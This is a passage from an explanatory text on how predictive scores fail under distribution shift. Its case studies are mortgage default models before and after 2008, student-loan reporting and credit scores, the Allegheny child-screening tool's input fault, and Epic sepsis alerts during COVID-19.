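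In the recorded data, this is a concept shift. If lenders had recorded what the interviews revealed, it would have been a covariate shift, with more people in the risky group but the same risk within each group. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on which inputs the records contain.

Rajan and colleagues present the episode as an example of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had been using relationships in past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that such relationships result from decisions people made under the old conditions, and that people decide differently when conditions change. A model can therefore fit past data very well and still fail. In the mortgage market, investors' reliance on recorded inputs helped to change what those inputs indicated about the risk of default.

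If lenders had stopped using soft information, interest rates should have come to depend more on the recorded inputs. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), an earlier version of the article, reports that the FICO score and loan-to-value ratio explained 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and 50% by 2006.

Interest rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike. The spread shrank by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and by 2.5% a year for higher scores. This helps rule out the alternative explanation that cheap money from investors led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. Lenders who knew which borrowers were riskier would have charged them more, which would have widened the spread.

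### How far the old model fell short

To test the effect on predictions, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans issued between 1997 and 2000. They then predicted defaults within two years on loans issued from 2001 to 2006. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors they report.

| Year of loan | Actual default rate | Predicted default rate | Shortfall as a share of actual |
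|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 33% |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 56% |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 77% |

As a check, they repeated the exercise within the period of low securitisation, using models fitted to earlier years to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. For borrowers with little documentation, the predictions were too low by only about one percentage point.

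The errors after 2000 were largest where soft information should have mattered most. For 2006 loans, the researchers estimated that the error was about 8 percentage points larger when the borrower's FICO score was 70 points lower, and about 2 points larger when the loan-to-value ratio was 10 points higher. The error was also larger for "low-documentation" borrowers, who gave no proof of income, so a lender could learn about it only by asking further questions. Even when the researchers refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20.1 points for these borrowers and 9.8 points for those who proved their income and assets.

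Two details weaken the case for the early years. In 2001 and 2002 the errors were about equal for both documentation groups, although lenders were already selling far more of their loans than before. The model also uses the loan's interest rate, and each percentage point adds 0.23 to the log-odds of default. Mortgage rates across the United States fell by roughly two points between 2000 and 2003, which alone would have cut the predicted odds by more than a third without making any borrower safer. The gap between documentation groups from 2003 onwards is better evidence, because the general fall in rates affected both groups.

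Falling house prices clearly caused some of the later defaults, so the researchers added to the model the actual change in state house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known in advance. With yearly refitting, this reduced the error for 2005 loans from 8.3 points to 4.9, and for 2006 loans from 15.1 to 6.1. It made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. The loss of screening may not explain all of the remaining error, because the model's estimate of the effect of house prices came mostly from years when they rose.

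### Thirteen years of loans in every combination

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, asked whether default models also fail without a boom in securitisation. Their data cover about 24 million mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016 to borrowers with good and bad credit. Private companies packaged about 42% of new mortgages into securities in 2006, but that market collapsed around 2008, and its share was only 2% in 2019. Kiefer and Mayock could therefore use the later loans to test default models in a market with almost no private securitisation.

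The researchers trained a model on the loans from one year and used it to predict defaults in each of the 13 years. They repeated this with every year as the training year, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 combinations, and analysed home purchases and refinancing separately. For a model trained on year j and tested on year k, they measured the expected-versus-actual error:

EvA(j, k) = 100 × [E(j, k) − D(k)] / D(k)

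D(k) is the number of loans from year k that defaulted within two years. E(j, k) is the expected number, which for logistic regression is the sum of the predicted probabilities. The percentage error can't fall below −100% but has no upper limit, so overprediction looks larger than underprediction by the same factor. Predicting four times the actual number of defaults gives an error of +300%, while predicting a quarter of the actual number gives −75%.

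Of the purchase loans issued in 2007, 11.8% defaulted, compared with 1.4% of those issued in 2015. A logistic regression model trained on 2007 loans overpredicted defaults in 2015 by 363%, and one trained on 2015 loans underpredicted defaults in 2007 by 85%. Errors could be large even with a gap of one year. A model trained on 2006 loans underpredicted the next year's defaults by 37% for purchases and 52% for refinancing. The models did much better when conditions were calm. One trained on 2012 purchase loans had errors between −20% and +5% for the following four years.

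Part of the difference between 2007 and 2015 is a covariate shift, because the average FICO score of buyers rose from 705 to 737. The 2007 model's error of +363% on the 2015 loans means that it predicted a default rate of 6.6%. Based on that prediction, the change in recorded features accounts for roughly the fall from 11.8% to 6.6%. The rest of the fall, from 6.6% to 1.4%, occurred among borrowers and loans with the same recorded features.

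Kiefer and Mayock next gave the models the actual changes in local house prices, local unemployment and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan, which a forecaster would not have known when the loan was made. This reduced the 2006 model's error in predicting 2007 defaults from −37% to −12% for purchase loans, and from −52% to −32% for refinancing. Errors remained large when the training year and the predicted year were further apart. A model trained on 2005 purchase loans overpredicted defaults in 2015 by 109%, and one trained on 2015 loans underpredicted defaults in 2005 by 74%.

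The researchers also tried a more flexible method, random forests of 2,000 decision trees, in case the logistic formula was too simple. The forests had the same information about the future but usually did worse. One trained on 2007 purchase loans predicted 543 defaults among the 2015 loans, but 9,619 occurred.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forests. The researchers trained the trees on samples in which half the loans had defaulted. For logistic regression, they had added up predicted probabilities, but for the forests they counted a loan as an expected default if at least 70% of the trees voted for default. They had chosen that threshold using loans from 2004, and such a count can be far off in another year even if the forest ranks borrowers correctly. Extra flexibility did not fix the level of the predictions, but forests may still rank borrowers well.

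### Why the size of the loan mattered more in a falling market

Kiefer and Mayock attribute the instability to events after a loan begins. In one theory, people default when they owe more than the home is worth (negative equity). In another, they default when negative equity coincides with a financial shock such as losing a job. A lender can't observe these events in advance, so its model relies on inputs that help predict them.

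A simplified version of their algebra shows the consequence. Let V be the loan-to-value ratio, and let the chance of default depend on whether a triggering event occurs:

chance of default = β₀ + β₁ × chance of event

chance of event = δ₀ + δ₁ × V

Substituting the second line into the first gives

chance of default = (β₀ + β₁δ₀) + β₁δ₁ × V

A model fitted to loan records estimates the product β₁δ₁. Even if borrowers always respond to negative equity in the same way, so that β₁ stays constant, the estimate changes with δ₁. This second factor is small when house prices rise everywhere, because hardly any borrowers have negative equity, and large when prices fall, because the borrowers with the smallest down payments reach negative equity first.

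Researchers used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American households since 1968, to measure how the link between loan-to-value ratios and negative equity changed. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher raised the chance of negative equity two years later by about 1 percentage point. For households surveyed in 2009, it raised the chance by 5.3 points. Among the 108 households in the sample with a mortgage from 2007, about a quarter had negative equity by 2009.

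The default models show a similar change. Among 2007 purchase loans, borrowing more than 99% of the home's value added about 18 percentage points to the risk of default, compared with borrowing less than 60%. Among 2016 loans, it added 0.9 points, about one-twentieth as much. The overall default rate fell less, to between a sixth and a seventh of its 2007 level, so that drop can't account for the whole change.

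The effect of credit scores was steadier than the paper's phrase "similarly unstable" suggests. Compared with a score below 550, a FICO score above 800 lowered the risk of default by 36 points in 2007 and by 4.8 points in 2016. The effect shrank to about one-seventh of its earlier size, roughly in line with the fall in the default rate. The link between loan-to-value ratio and default appears to have changed much more than the link with credit score.

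Kiefer and Mayock also apply the Lucas critique, but to borrowers instead of lenders. People decide how much to borrow partly based on where they expect house prices to go, so the loan-to-value ratio carries some information about their expectations. In surveys from 2003 to 2006, those expectations broadly matched what prices then did, but from 2007 they did not, and the information in the ratio changed as the expectations did.

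### What training across the credit cycle repaired

If a model trained on a single year fits one kind of economy too closely, training on many years may help. Kiefer and Mayock tested this by leaving out one year at a time, training on the other 12 and predicting defaults in the missing year. The table gives the lowest and highest errors for purchase loans.

| Model | Trained on one year | Trained on all other years |
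|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, facts known when the loan began | −85% to +363% | −55% to +112% |
| Logistic regression, with the later economy | −90% to +166% | −16% to +32% |
| Random forest, with the later economy | −99% to +455% | −86% to +216% |

For logistic regression, the wider history removed the most extreme errors. It worked best when the model was also given data on the later economy, because a model needs data from both rising and falling markets to learn how each affects borrowers. For 2007 purchase loans, the error was −55% without the later economic data and −4% with it.

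Adding information about the later economy helped much less for refinancing loans. The model still overpredicted defaults by 303% for 2014 loans and 563% for 2015 loans. These results call for some caution because the paper gives the same errors for 2006 and 2007 refinancing loans with and without the economic information, and two different models would be unlikely to produce identical errors. Training random forests on more years of data prevented some of the worst underpredictions but often increased overprediction.

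No lender could have achieved these results at the time. The model for 2005 loans was trained on loans issued up to 2016, and the best version also used data on how the economy later developed. A lender in 2006 had no recent national fall in house prices to learn from. Rajan and colleagues tried yearly refitting, which is closer to what lenders could have done then, and it reduced the error for 2006 loans from 25.5 points to 15.1.

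Researchers disagree about whether training on a longer history helps. Rajan and colleagues warn that it is likely to make predictions worse, because it mixes loans made under different incentives. For logistic regression, Kiefer and Mayock found that a wider mix of years usually kept errors away from the extremes, but did not always beat a single well-chosen year. They suggest that training on years with similar economic conditions might do better still, though choosing those years again requires a forecast of the economy.

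### How the two explanations fit together

Kiefer and Mayock find the securitisation account unsatisfying because their models failed even when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Their results show that a default model can fail without a securitisation boom, but not that securitisation was harmless before 2008. Lenders also tightened their standards after the crash. If they did so partly through checks that the records omit, borrowers with the same recorded features would have become safer, which would be the reverse of the mechanism Rajan and colleagues describe.

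Kiefer and Mayock's own results are consistent with both accounts. Their best model for purchase loans, trained on all other years and given data on the later economy, underpredicted defaults for every year from 2004 to 2008, by 4% to 16%. It overpredicted them in six of the next eight years. Loans from the boom were therefore somewhat riskier than their recorded features and the later economy would imply. Weaker screening would produce this pattern, but so could other unrecorded differences between the periods.

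The two studies also examined different borrowers. Rajan and colleagues studied only subprime loans that lenders had sold, and soft information matters most for borrowers with weak credit and little proof of income. Careless screening of these borrowers would have a smaller effect on the total error in a sample of the whole market. The economy probably explains most of the error across the whole market, while lost screening added to it among the riskiest loans.

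### Whether the order of borrowers held

Both studies mainly measure whether a model predicts the right number of defaults. Kiefer and Mayock chose this measure deliberately. Lenders need accurate predictions of default rates to price loans and set aside money for losses, but they only need to rank applicants by risk to decide which to approve first.

For each later year, Rajan and colleagues ran a new logistic regression with the old model's predictions as the input. The regression sets its own level and slope, so predictions that are too low overall do not worsen the fit. The fit, measured by a statistic called pseudo R², was 7% for the original loans, 3% for 2001 loans and 1% for 2006 loans. This suggests that the model ranked borrowers less well over time, but pseudo R² also depends on the default rate and on how much borrowers differ, so it is no substitute for an AUC.

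The changing effect of the loan-to-value ratio also implies that some borrowers changed places in the risk ranking, which recalibration can't reproduce. Two borrowers with equal down payments and different credit scores would probably have kept their order through the crisis. But when prices fell, a borrower with a good score and almost no down payment would have become riskier than one with a weaker score and a large down payment.

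More recently, Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans issued from 2007 to 2018 to track ranking and calibration separately. For each year from 2010, they measured ranking by the AUC and calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed default rates. They compared a model left unchanged after 2009 with one recalibrated every year and one refitted every year to the previous three years of loans. They also tested policies that updated the model only when the inputs had changed enough, some of which also waited for signs of worse performance.

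Their main interest was stability, which they measured as the average yearly change in the two quantities:

V = average of |change in AUC| + |change in calibration error|

A low value does not mean that a model is good. A model with an AUC of 0.60 and the same calibration error every year would count as perfectly stable, and a sudden improvement would count as instability.

Their cost comparison is more informative about the ranking of borrowers. They set the cost of refitting a model at 5 units and of recalibrating it at 1, so refitting in all nine years cost 45. The selective policies they favour cut this by about 73%, to roughly 12 units, enough for two refits at most. These policies ranked borrowers only modestly less accurately than yearly refitting did, so a ranking can evidently remain useful for several years. But Rahman and Tabassum describe their data as credit-risk records, without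 identifying the loans as mortgages, and all nine test years fall after the crash, when mortgage default rates were also mostly declining.

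## Scores built on altered or faulty records: student loans and child-protection calls

Mortgage lenders recorded credit scores and loan sizes in much the same way before and after 2008, but the risk behind those numbers changed. Between 2020 and 2025, the federal government changed what went into the credit reports of millions of Americans with student loans, and this measurement shift affected their credit scores. A much smaller measurement shift occurred in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault fed false zeros into a model that helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

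### How late student loans vanished from credit reports

In March 2020 the US government paused payments on federal student loans, and the pause lasted until September 2023. The government also had all delinquent loans not yet in default marked as current. In late 2022 a programme called Fresh Start marked defaulted loans as current too. For a year after the pause ended, a period known as the on-ramp, borrowers owed payments again, but the credit bureaus, which compile people's borrowing records, received no reports of missed ones.

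Before the pandemic, "current" on a credit report meant that a student-loan borrower was keeping up with any payments due. During the payment pause it meant that no payment was due, and during the on-ramp that followed it also covered borrowers who had missed a payment. Scoring formulas still counted "current" in the borrower's favour.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York measured the effect on Equifax credit scores in *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025). Among borrowers who were delinquent but not in default in 2019, the median score rose from 501 to 575 within a year. Among those in default in 2019, it rose from 564 to 608 around the time of Fresh Start. By the end of 2024, the two groups' scores were 103 and 72 points above their 2019 levels, while the scores of borrowers who were current throughout 2019 had stayed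 fairly flat. The share of student-loan borrowers with a subprime score, below 620, fell from 36.3% to 28.3%.

Some of these borrowers' scores would have recovered without the relabelling, because a late payment counts for less as it ages. The Fed gives no figures for an earlier group of delinquent borrowers that would show how many. The jump in the first year is the clearest sign of the policy's effect.

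Credit scores also rose in the wider population, mainly among people with low scores. The Philadelphia Fed (2024) found that the 10th percentile of scores rose from 535 to 561 between early 2020 and mid-2021, while the 90th stayed at about 820. According to the CFPB, the federal consumer regulator, the share of people in the lowest score tier who were still there a year later fell from 79% before the pandemic to 74% during it.

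By September 2024, missed student loan payments had returned to their old level but were not reflected in credit scores. The New York Fed combined credit files with the Education Department's loan data and estimated that 15.6% of student debt was more than 30 days overdue, compared with about 14% in 2019. Some 9.7 million people owed the overdue debt. Credit reports showed a delinquency rate below 1%.

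### The return of missed payments in 2025

Late federal student loans began to reappear on credit reports in the first quarter of 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) reports that more than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers saw their credit scores fall by over 100 points that quarter, and more than a million of them lost at least 150. More than half of the newly delinquent already had subprime scores and little access to credit. But 2.4 million had scores above 620, and many of them would have qualified for a car loan, mortgage or credit card a few months earlier.

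The New York Fed had also calculated how far a new student-loan delinquency lowered scores between 2016 and 2019, which allows a comparison:

| Score before the delinquency | Average fall, 2016–2019 | Average fall, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 87 | 74 |
| 620 to 719 | 143 to 165 | 140 |
| 720 and above | 165 to 171 | 177 |

The penalty had hardly changed, so the scoring formula worked in 2025 as it had before the pandemic, and the sudden fall came from the records fed into it.

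The records were still incomplete. FICO, whose score most large US lenders use, reported in autumn 2025 that 6.1 million people had a student-loan delinquency added to their files between February and April, and their scores fell by 69 points on average. Another 1.9 million owed payments and had made none since October 2024, but their files did not yet show a delinquency, and their average score rose by 2 points.

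### Whether risk had changed along with the scores

A simple calculation shows what hidden delinquency does to a score. Suppose that credit files list 100 student-loan borrowers as current. Those who really are paying have a chance r₀ of defaulting on some other loan. A share q are behind on their student loans, and their chance is higher, r₁. The default rate for the whole group is

(1 − q) × r₀ + q × r₁

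If r₀ is 5%, r₁ is 20% and q is 14%, the rate is 7.1%. A lender expects 5% if it assumes that everyone listed as current is paying. Recalibration can raise the prediction to 7.1% for all 100, but it can't identify the 14 riskier people, because their files look like everyone else's. Only a better record can restore the information missing from the ranking.

On this account, the return of reporting should have repaired the scores if r₁ was the same as before the pandemic, but there are reasons to doubt that it was. FICO notes that many borrowers had not made a payment since 2020, or ever, and that they faced unfamiliar procedures, servicing problems and, for a time, no consequences for missing a payment. If some of the people who fell behind were confused rather than short of money, a missed student-loan payment was a weaker sign of trouble in 2025 than in 2019, and the old penalty was too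 harsh. That would be a concept shift in addition to the measurement shift.

Government payments and lower spending also helped people keep up with other debts in 2020 and 2021, so higher scores in those years partly reflected a real drop in risk. Lenders had to judge whether the drop would last after the help ended.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell scores or credit data. An exception is *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (2023), by Sánchez and Mori of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They compared credit-card delinquency in the whole population with delinquency among people whose score had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic the two rates moved similarly. Afterwards the gap widened and stayed wider than in the past, which suggests that people who crossed 600 during the pandemic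 were less financially secure than earlier improvers. Sánchez and Mori call this evidence suggestive. They did not compare improvers with other people who had the same score, so the gap could also have widened because more of the recent group ended up only just above 600.

TransUnion, another credit bureau, found that some people who took out personal loans in 2021 after moving up to a better score tier later fell behind at rates typical of people with lower scores. *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”*, from FICO's competitor VantageScore, argues the opposite, citing lower default rates in each score band for people scored in September 2020 and followed through 2022 than for people scored in 2017 or 2018. Both findings can be true, because defaults were unusually rare for everyone while relief lasted, and a band's average default rate can be low even if the people who recently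 entered it are riskier than those who were already there.

FICO's own figures show how much the meaning of a given score has moved. They give the share of existing accounts that became at least 90 days late in the year after scoring:

| Loan and score band | 2008–09 | Early pandemic | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card, 600–649 | 12.8% | 5.9% | 12.0% |
| Personal loan, 650–699 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
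| Car loan, 580–619 | 6.6% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Mortgage, 660–699 | 5.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The early-pandemic column covers the year from April 2020, except for car loans, where it covers the year from April 2021. For credit cards, the default rate at the same score was twice as high four years later. Car and personal loans had higher default rates at these scores in 2024–25 than during the worst of the 2008–09 recession. FICO calls the link between score and default "dynamic and not fixed" and attributes the changes largely to the economy and to lenders' approval standards. Those standards also complicated the mortgage case. The table doesn't show how much of the change came from these causes and how much from scores that relief had raised. A cause that affects all borrowers, such as inflation, could raise defaults in every score band without changing anyone's place in the ranking.

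### Car loans after the scores fell

The best-known claim that the 2025 falls in credit scores exaggerated people's risk is about car loans. It comes from an interview that Shams Blanc, who runs FICO's scores for the car industry, gave to Cox Automotive, which provides services to car dealers and lenders. FICO sells the score, so it has an interest in defending it and in persuading lenders to buy more detailed data.

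About two million people with car loans had a student-loan delinquency added to their credit files in early 2025, and one in five of them saw their credit scores fall by at least 100 points. Many who became subprime as a result were still paying for their cars on time. Blanc says that the scores "revealed risk that had been hidden", but also that student-loan delinquencies distorted one input without much change in how people repaid. These statements are easier to reconcile if they refer to different debts. The same score has to cover both student loans and car loans. Someone who has stopped paying a student loan is a worse risk for a student lender, but may still put the car payment first because a lender can repossess a car quickly.

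FICO also found that the delinquency rate among subprime car borrowers with student loans had fallen by about five percentage points. Blanc calls this a mirage. Suppose that 20 of 100 subprime borrowers are late with their car payments. If 33 people who pay on time join the group because of their student loans, the rate drops to 20 in 133, or 15%, although nobody has paid any better. The subprime label has lost precision, because a smaller share of the people it flags are late. A lender that tracked only the delinquency rate in each score band would mistake this for an improvement.

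A further year of data suggests that the newly subprime group is riskier than it first seemed. In its autumn report, FICO (2026) found that among people with a student-loan delinquency in the past year, 30.4% of those with credit cards were also behind on their cards, and 25.5% of those with personal loans were behind on those loans. The figures for car loans and mortgages were 20.2% and 15.4%. These rates are well above those of other borrowers, and FICO now describes student-loan trouble as a marker of broader financial pressure. Still, about four in five of those with car loans were keeping up with them.

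Neither set of figures settles whether the 2025 scores were too low. Testing that would require comparing people with the same score, such as 610, some of whom fell there because of a student loan while others had been there for years. If the first group defaulted on car loans less often over the next year, the penalty was too large for car lenders. FICO's averages for whole score bands can't show this difference. Among people scored in April 2025, the rate of serious delinquency on car loans over the next year rose in the lowest band and stayed flat in the others. But people who became subprime purely because of student-loan reporting, and who were still paying for their cars, made up less than 3% of subprime car borrowers, so even if none of them defaulted, they could have lowered a 25% delinquency rate by less than one percentage point.

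### False zeros in Allegheny County

When someone reports suspected child neglect in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help make this decision. Its first version combined two models, one estimating the chance that a child would be placed outside the home and the other the chance of another report. Each model turned its prediction into a score from 1 to 20, with 5% of past cases at each level, and the worker saw the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

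After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been calculating some inputs wrongly. Its live database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, such as earlier contact with child welfare services. The fault did not affect the 2010 to 2014 records that the developers had used to fit the models, so the formula itself was sound.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the accident to test whether staff follow a wrong score. They calculated the correct scores for calls up to December 2017. They excluded cases that the law requires the county to investigate and cases already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports, from before and after the launch, in which the worker could choose whether the county would investigate.

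Most scores were right or close to right, although a few placement scores were more than 12 points too low. Even a one-point error mattered at the cut-off between 17 and 18. According to the published rates, workers investigated 71% of all cases that should have received the mandatory flag, 57% of those that received it by mistake, and 66% of all flagged cases. If they investigated correctly flagged cases at the same 71% rate, roughly a third of the flags were mistakes.

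### Whether call workers followed the wrong scores

Staff followed 57% of the mistaken flags, compared with 66% of all flags. This understates the gap between mistaken and correct flags, because the 66% includes both.

Workers were much better at correcting for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When the displayed score was too high, their decisions differed clearly only in the top band. Scores that are too high send investigators to families who do not need them.

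The investigators' findings support the workers' judgement. In the same band of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the score, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), so it could not have influenced them.

It is less clear that workers noticed the errors. They had heard the call and could read the same records that the tool had misread. A worker who ignored the screen would also investigate more of the families with long histories, and false zeros would tend to lower those families' scores. The results show that staff had good information of their own, but they could have used it without suspecting the score. In *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), an evaluation for the Allegheny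 County Department of Human Services that overlapped with the period of the fault, 72% of call screeners said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate, but people also say this of tools that are working.

Another result raises doubts about how much the score influenced decisions. Among cases that should have received the mandatory flag, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw. Yet that share had risen from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. If workers also investigated more of the cases with wrongly low scores, the displayed score can't have caused the rise. The county's documents, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), describe new rules for home visits that began with the tool, though De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign of a policy change at the time. Staff now had to visit if a report was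 a family's fourth in two years and nobody had investigated before. That could have led to more investigations of families with long records, with or without a score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues name other limits. They studied past events rather than running an experiment, so they couldn't determine which features of the system helped. They also couldn't reproduce the fault for earlier calls, so they couldn't use the faulty scores for a before-and-after comparison. The staff had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and people trained with it from the start might rely on it more.

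### What the county changed afterwards

The county replaced the first version in December 2018, changing the data sources, the screen and the predicted outcome. Later versions no longer predicted whether a child would be reported again, because a high score on that outcome could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

The screen now shows less detail for very high and very low scores. By 2024, if a case scored 18 to 20 and the household included a child under 16, the worker saw a "high-risk protocol" label and no number, and the software selected an investigation by default. A score of 12 or less, with all the children aged at least 7, produced a "low-risk" label and a default of no investigation. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. A worker who sees only a label can't tell whether the score barely reached the cut-off, so a small input error in a case scoring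 near 18 would be harder to suspect than in 2016.

Independent researchers later found that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time (Medical Xpress, 2022). In interviews cited in the county's review, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool, and some reran it with slightly different data to work out how it calculated its scores. A Stanford team compared outcomes before the launch with those from late 2019 to early 2021. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), reports more investigations of high-scoring children, fewer of low-scoring ones, and smaller gaps between Black and white children. The first version had been retired before late 2019, so the evaluation does not measure the fault's effects. The tool is still in use, according to the county's current page on it.

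### Which checks would catch each problem

The student-loan policy changed what a correct record meant, while the Allegheny fault produced an incorrect copy of a correct record. A check that detects one problem can therefore miss the other.

| Check | Student-loan reporting | Allegheny fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate past scores from stored records | Misses it, because the stored file also says "current" | Catches it, because live and recalculated inputs differ |
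| Track how often each input takes each value | Catches it, because late student loans almost disappear | Catches it if the false zeros are common enough |
| Compare with a second source | Works for the on-ramp, but not for the pause | Works, because the case file shows the missing history |
| Compare outcomes for people with the same score | Slow, and relief lowers defaults at the same time | Slow, and mild errors may not show |

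De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the Allegheny fault by recalculation. An agency can run the same check every night if it stores the inputs that the live system used. It should recalculate them from a copy of the database as it stood at the time of the call, because records also change for good reasons. For example, staff may later identify a different person as the perpetrator. The agency can also test the live system without real cases, by running a few invented families with known histories through it and checking that it returns the expected scores.

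None of this would have helped a lender in 2020, because every program was working correctly. The lender needed someone to read the government's announcement and ask which inputs it affected. A count of late student loans would have confirmed the answer, and a later section covers the statistics for such monitoring. The second source was also flawed, because during the on-ramp the Education Department reset loans to current once they were more than 90 days overdue. Its delinquency figures therefore dropped in 2024 although borrowers had not caught up. No second source could exist for the pause itself, since nobody was recording who would have paid if a payment had been due.

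People can sometimes spot an error in their own records if they can see them. FICO's 2026 survey found that 72% of US adults check their credit score several times a year, and a sudden fall of 100 points is hard to miss. In Allegheny County, families and their lawyers are not allowed to know their child-protection score, according to Associated Press reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, so they can't point out when it ignores part of their history or counts something that never happened.

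The repairs also differed. Once the county had corrected the queries, the original formula could give the right scores again without refitting. A lender could not restore a missing payment history, and refitting was risky because credit files from 2020 to 2024 contain almost no late federal student loans. A model fitted to those files would have had little chance to learn what a late student loan implies, just before millions of late loans reappeared. It was safer to treat a "current" status on a federal student loan from those years as missing information and to rely more on debts the borrower still had to pay.

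## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals before and during COVID-19

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals watch for sepsis with the Epic Sepsis Model, a score that Epic Systems supplies as part of its medical-records software. The student-loan and Allegheny scores went wrong because of the records behind them. In the spring of 2020, the sepsis score had the same formula and kinds of input as before, but the hospitals' patients were very different.

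In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere reported that this model's alerts had surged when COVID-19 arrived, and that it had ranked patients poorly in 2018 and 2019. These findings are easy to confuse. The poor ranking came before COVID-19, so the pandemic can't have caused it, and alerts can surge whether the ranking is good or bad.

### How a score becomes an alert

Epic fitted the original version of its sepsis model, a logistic regression with shrunken coefficients, to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The software recalculates every patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that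 the score is the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours.

Each hospital chooses its own cut-off. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a value from 5 to 8 and that a Michigan committee chose 6. If the scores were accurate percentage probabilities, a cut-off of 6 would mean accepting up to about 16 false alarms for each correct alert.

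Because the score is updated often, a patient has many chances to reach the cut-off. At Michigan, the median stay of a patient without sepsis was 86 hours, long enough for about 260 scores, and a single score of 6 or more triggers an alert. A larger share of patients therefore trigger an alert at some point in their stay than on a given day.

### More alerts from fewer patients

For *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected scores from health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case. At every hospital, they counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, with at most one alert per patient per day.

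| Week | Patients in hospital per day | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, the share with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43%. These figures fit together because

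alerts per day = patients in hospital × share with an alert

The number of patients fell by 35%, but the share with sepsis alerts rose from 9.4% to 20.5%, so the number of patients with alerts rose by more than 40%.

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and so had fewer patients. Patients who come in for planned operations are usually less ill than the rest. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen to 14% without anyone scoring higher. Cancellations therefore explain at most this increase, which is less than half of the rise. They explain none of the 410 extra alerts a day, because removing patients doesn't add alerts.

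The two effects appeared in different weeks. In the two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30% and alerts rose by only 13%. In the third week, the number of patients hardly changed, but alerts rose by 31%, presumably because severely ill COVID-19 patients were arriving. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals and varied at smaller ones.

Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported so many alerts that the level felt untenable, according to Singh. More than a quarter of patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff have no time to respond.

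### Whether the extra alerts were false

Wong and colleagues counted alerts without checking which patients had sepsis, so their figures can't show whether the model became less accurate. Suppose 12% of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic were correct, or about 114. The share of correct alerts would then have fallen to 8% if all 410 extra daily alerts were false, but risen to 23% if half of them were correct.

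A higher rate of sepsis alone is unlikely to explain the surge. In Michigan's data from before the pandemic, the model triggered an alert in 33% of hospital stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without it, or 18% overall. In a pure base-rate shift, the first two rates stay fixed, so the overall rate would reach 25% only if half of all patients had sepsis, and it could never exceed 33%. These rates describe whole stays at one health system, so they are only a rough guide to daily alerts at 24 hospitals. Still, they suggest that patients with the same sepsis status were scoring higher than before, perhaps because they were sicker in other ways.

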